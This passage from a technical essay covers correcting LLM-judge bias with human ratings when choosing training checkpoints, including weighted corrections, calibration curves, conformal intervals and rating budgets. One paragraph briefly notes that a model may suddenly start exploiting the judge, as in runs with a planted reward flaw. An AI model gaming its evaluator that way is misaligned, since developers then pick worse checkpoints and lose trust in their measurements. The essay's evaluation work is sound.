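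Suppose the judge puts checkpoint A 3 points ahead of checkpoint B over 5,000 prompts. On another 200 prompts, the judge puts A 4 points ahead, but human raters put B 1 point ahead. The judge therefore overstates A's lead by 5 points on those 200 prompts. Subtracting that from the original lead gives 3 − 5 = −2, which puts B 2 points ahead.

That result is uncertain, because the correction replaces bias with random error. Its variance is

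Var(D) = σ_j²/N + (σ_h² + σ_j² − 2ρσ_hσ_j)/n,

where σ_h and σ_j are the standard deviations of the human and judge differences and ρ is the correlation between them. If the ratings of the two checkpoints differ on about 20% of prompts and ρ is 0.5, the standard error is 3.2 points and the 95% interval runs from about −8 to +4. The 200 human ratings alone would have given the same standard error, so in this case the judge's thousands of scores added nothing.

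A weight w, which controls how much the judge counts, fixes this:

D_w = H + w(J_N − J_n).

H is the average human difference on the rated prompts, J_n is the judge's average difference on those same prompts, and J_N is its average on the rest. With w = 1 this is the original correction, and with w = 0 it ignores the judge. If the number of judged prompts is unlimited, the best weight is ρσ_h/σ_j, and the variance falls to

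σ_h²(1 − ρ²)/n.

An estimate from human ratings alone has a variance of σ_h²/n, so adding the judge reduces the number of ratings needed for the same precision by a fraction ρ². In the example, the best weight is about 0.5, which gives a corrected lead of −1.5 points with a standard error of 2.8. In practice, the developer also has to estimate the weight, and that estimate is unreliable with only a few dozen ratings.

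The table shows how many prompts people would have to rate for the true gap between two checkpoints to equal two standard errors. It again assumes that the human ratings differ on 20% of prompts and that judged prompts are unlimited.

| Correlation ρ | Ratings saved | 10-point gap | 5-point gap | 3-point gap | 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (people only) | 0% | 80 | 320 | 890 | 8,000 |
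| 0.27 | 7% | 74 | 300 | 820 | 7,400 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 60 | 240 | 670 | 6,000 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 41 | 160 | 450 | 4,100 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 15 | 61 | 170 | 1,500 |

The relevant correlation is between differences in scores rather than the scores themselves. In Landesberg's Chatbot Arena data, the overall correlation of 0.47 would suggest a saving of 22%, but the correlation among answers to the same prompt is only 0.27, which gives a saving of 7%. A few hundred ratings are therefore enough to confirm a gap of 5 points, but not the gaps of a point or less that were typical between the best and last checkpoints in Chang and colleagues' runs.

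The correction also makes the judge's results match the ratings people give to the specific question they were asked. In the example with borderline answers, forced-choice ratings would have given checkpoint 1 a 10-point lead, and a perfectly corrected judge would have given it the same lead.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that, when scores are either 0 or 1, no unbiased method using the same randomly sampled data can beat the weighted correction. The judge can therefore multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²).

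Their main theorem gives a case in which this factor can't exceed two. Let b be the share of a model's answers that are truly good, and let the agreement be the share of answers on which the judge's verdict is correct. If

0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ b,

then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge saves at most half of the labels. A judge that passed every answer would have an agreement of exactly b. The condition therefore describes judges whose verdicts are correct no more often than automatic approval would be.

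For example, suppose 90 of a checkpoint's 100 answers are good. The judge fails all 10 bad answers but also 10 good ones, so its agreement is 90%. The correlation is 0.67, and the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by 44%. Another judge passes 81 of the good answers and 9 of the bad ones. Its agreement is 82% and its average score is exactly right. But it passes good and bad answers at the same rate, so the correlation is zero and it saves no labels.

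People often summarise the theorem as a rule that using a judge weaker than the model it evaluates can't save more than half the labels. That summary fits tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. The limit can still apply when the judge is a much stronger model than the checkpoints, as it often is in checkpoint selection, because the theorem's condition concerns the judge's agreement with people on the task, not its general ability. For example, the limit applies if a late checkpoint gives acceptable answers 92% of the time and a leading model agrees with people on 88% of those answers.

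The limit doesn't apply when the score is a win rate near 50%, as when the developer compares two similar checkpoints directly. Any judge better than a coin toss then has an agreement above b, but the savings may still be small. If the true win rate is 50% and errors are equally common in both directions, the correlation is 2 × agreement − 1. An agreement of 65% then saves 9% of the labels, 80% saves 36%, and saving more than half requires an agreement above 85%.

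Dorner and colleagues also give a higher limit for judges that are better than the model. It is 2/ε, where ε is the judge's error rate divided by the model's. If a checkpoint fails on 40% of prompts and the judge is wrong on 10%, ε is 0.25 and the limit is a factor of eight. But if the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, the actual factor is only 2.7.

In the experiments, the factor stayed below two on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as judge. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts always helped, and raised the factor slightly above two for a model 5 percentage points less accurate than the judge. A developer who plans to correct the scores should therefore collect graded scores where possible. These judges all date from 2024 or earlier, so a current model judging small checkpoints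 could save more human ratings.

### Calibrating scores on a labelled sample

A developer can also use human ratings to convert individual judge scores into expected human ratings, instead of correcting an average. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fit a curve for this conversion. The curve may be flat in places but can never fall as the judge score rises. A second version also accounts for answer length, so a long answer and a short one with the same judge score can get different expected ratings. The developer fits the curve on a small sample of answers with human ratings, applies it to all the judged answers and averages the results.

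The method then tests the curve on each new system. People rate a few of the system's answers, and the developer checks whether the average difference between their ratings and the curve's predictions is zero. If it isn't, the developer has to refit the curve or report no score for that system.

Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts with five systems, one of which was deliberately unhelpful. With labels for 5% of the prompts, about 250, the method ordered 99% of system pairs correctly. The average was 94% across all the settings they tried. The total cost was 14 times lower than labelling everything.

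In 50 repetitions, the usual 95% confidence intervals around the raw judge scores never contained the true value, because they accounted for random error but not for bias. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The curve failed the test on the unhelpful system, whose answers it scored 0.31 too high on a 0-to-1 scale.

But the labels came from GPT-5, not from people, so the experiment shows only that a small sample can align a cheap judge with an expensive one. Human ratings are noisier, so it would probably take more of them to reach the same precision. The unhelpful system also made the ranking easier, since it was in four of the ten possible pairs.

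A small test can easily miss a bias that would change the choice between checkpoints. If the differences between ratings and predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 50 ratings has a standard error of 0.028. A bias of 0.03 would usually go unnoticed, even though it could reverse the order of two checkpoints that are 0.02 apart.

### Using ratings of other models

A developer who can't collect ratings may still be able to use public ones. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) estimate a new model's Chatbot Arena rating from a judge's verdicts, using human votes on other models to find out how wrong the judge tends to be.

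Eight judges each scored about 25,000 comparisons among 55 models. When every verdict counted as a full win, loss or tie, the judges ranked the models well, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98. But they exaggerated the differences between the models' ratings, with average errors of 28 to 63 points, probably because a narrow win counted as much as a clear one.

Kargi and Salinas therefore converted the difference s between the two answers' scores into a probability of winning, logistic(βs), where β is a constant fitted to the data. With a β of 0.8, for instance, a 0.61-point lead becomes a 62% chance of winning and a 1.54-point lead becomes 77%. This reduced the average error on models left out of the fitting to 17.9 rating points.

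To show how far off a new model's estimate might be, they used conformal prediction, which builds an interval from past errors. For each model with human ratings, they divided the size of the judge's error by the estimate's standard error. With 54 such models, a 90% interval extends above and below the estimate by the 50th smallest ratio times the new model's standard error. If that ratio is 2.5 and the standard error is 10 points, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 25 points.

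The 90% guarantee holds only if the new model is exchangeable with the others, meaning that its ratio is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. A checkpoint from a specialised training run may not meet this condition. The intervals are also too wide to separate neighbouring checkpoints, which might be 7 rating points apart. However, the intervals describe the error in a single model's rating, and much of that error may be the same for every checkpoint of a run and cancel when the developer compares them. The method is therefore more useful for comparing a finished model with public ones than for choosing a checkpoint.

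### Why early ratings may not fit late checkpoints

A correction measured at the start of a run can't be reused throughout if the judge's bias changes during training. In the invented run where a growing bias moved the judge's choice from epoch 4 to epoch 7, ratings collected at epoch 4 would show that the judge's score was 9 points too high. Subtracting 9 points from every epoch's score corrects epoch 4's score but doesn't change the order, so the judge still picks epoch 7.

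Corrections based on the judge's error rates have the same weakness. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the share s of good answers that a judge passes and the share f of bad answers that it passes. The simplest such correction solves the earlier formula, J = f + (s − f)Q, for the true score Q. If s is larger than f and both are the same for every checkpoint, the correction doesn't change the order of the checkpoints. It can change the choice only if the rates vary between checkpoints or between types of answer, so the paper includes a version that divides the answers into groups.

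Some evidence suggests that a judge adapted to weaker models does worse on stronger ones. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from models that solved 17 to 26% of a set of difficult mathematics problems. The judges were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on answers from models that solved 42 to 50%. Training the judges on the stronger models' answers instead raised their accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so the drop wasn't only because stronger models' answers are harder to judge. Two checkpoints from one training run will usually differ less in ability than these groups of models did.

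Kargi and Salinas tested eight judges. When each verdict counted as a full win or loss, the judges tended to underrate weak models and overrate strong ones. A correction fitted on the weak models would have raised the strong models' ratings, which were already too high.

### Finalists or the whole run

Suppose the developer of the invented run can collect 300 human ratings. One option is to have the judge pick three checkpoints and have people rate 100 answers from each. The judge's top three are epochs 6, 7 and 8, with true qualities of 58, 55.5 and 52. Even if people rank these three perfectly, the developer will choose epoch 6. The best checkpoint, epoch 4, is 2 points better, but people never rated it because the judge didn't pick it.

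The other option is to have people rate 150 answers from epoch 1 and 150 from epoch 8. If the judge disagrees with them on about a quarter of the answers, each estimate of the bias has a standard error of about 4 points. The estimated growth of the bias would then be 3 points per epoch, with a standard error of 0.8. Subtracting this growth from the judge's scores would reduce the expected regret from 4.5 points to about a third of a point.

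This works so well because the bias in the example grows linearly. If a model suddenly starts exploiting the judge, as in the runs where researchers planted a flaw in the reward, a line between the first and last checkpoints would be wrong for most of the run. Rating some answers from a middle checkpoint would reveal a large jump, but would leave fewer ratings for the first and last.

Rating only the finalists makes more sense if the judge's bias is roughly constant across checkpoints, because its shortlist is then likely to include a good checkpoint and people only have to settle the close cases. The developer usually doesn't know whether the bias is constant, so it makes sense to use some of the human ratings on an early and a late checkpoint first, and to correct the judge's scores if the bias has clearly changed, before choosing finalists. The finalists should include the last checkpoint,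 because the developer could use it without any selection.

The developer also has to divide the budget between human ratings and judge calls. Landesberg and Narayan give a square-root law for this. Applied to the weighted correction, it puts the best share of judged prompts for people to rate at

√[((1 − ρ²)/ρ²) × (cost of judging a prompt / cost of a human rating)].

If a human rating costs 100 times as much as a judge rating and the correlation between the two is 0.5, people should rate about 17% of the judged prompts. With a correlation of 0.7, the share falls to 10%. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, where 5% of the prompts had labels, about 90% of the remaining uncertainty came from fitting the curve to so few labels, so judging more prompts would hardly have reduced it.

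As with judge calls, one human rating on each of 300 prompts gives a more precise average than three on each of 100. Repeated ratings help measure how much people disagree, which matters more when choosing the judge.

The final check can be small if its purpose is to catch a serious failure. If 10% of the chosen checkpoint's answers contain an obvious fault, a person who reads 30 answers has a 96% chance of seeing at least one faulty answer. Measuring whether the checkpoint is better than the previous one is much harder. In a direct comparison on 100 prompts, the 95% interval for the win rate extends about 10 points each way, so the check would reveal a very bad choice but not a slightly wrong one.
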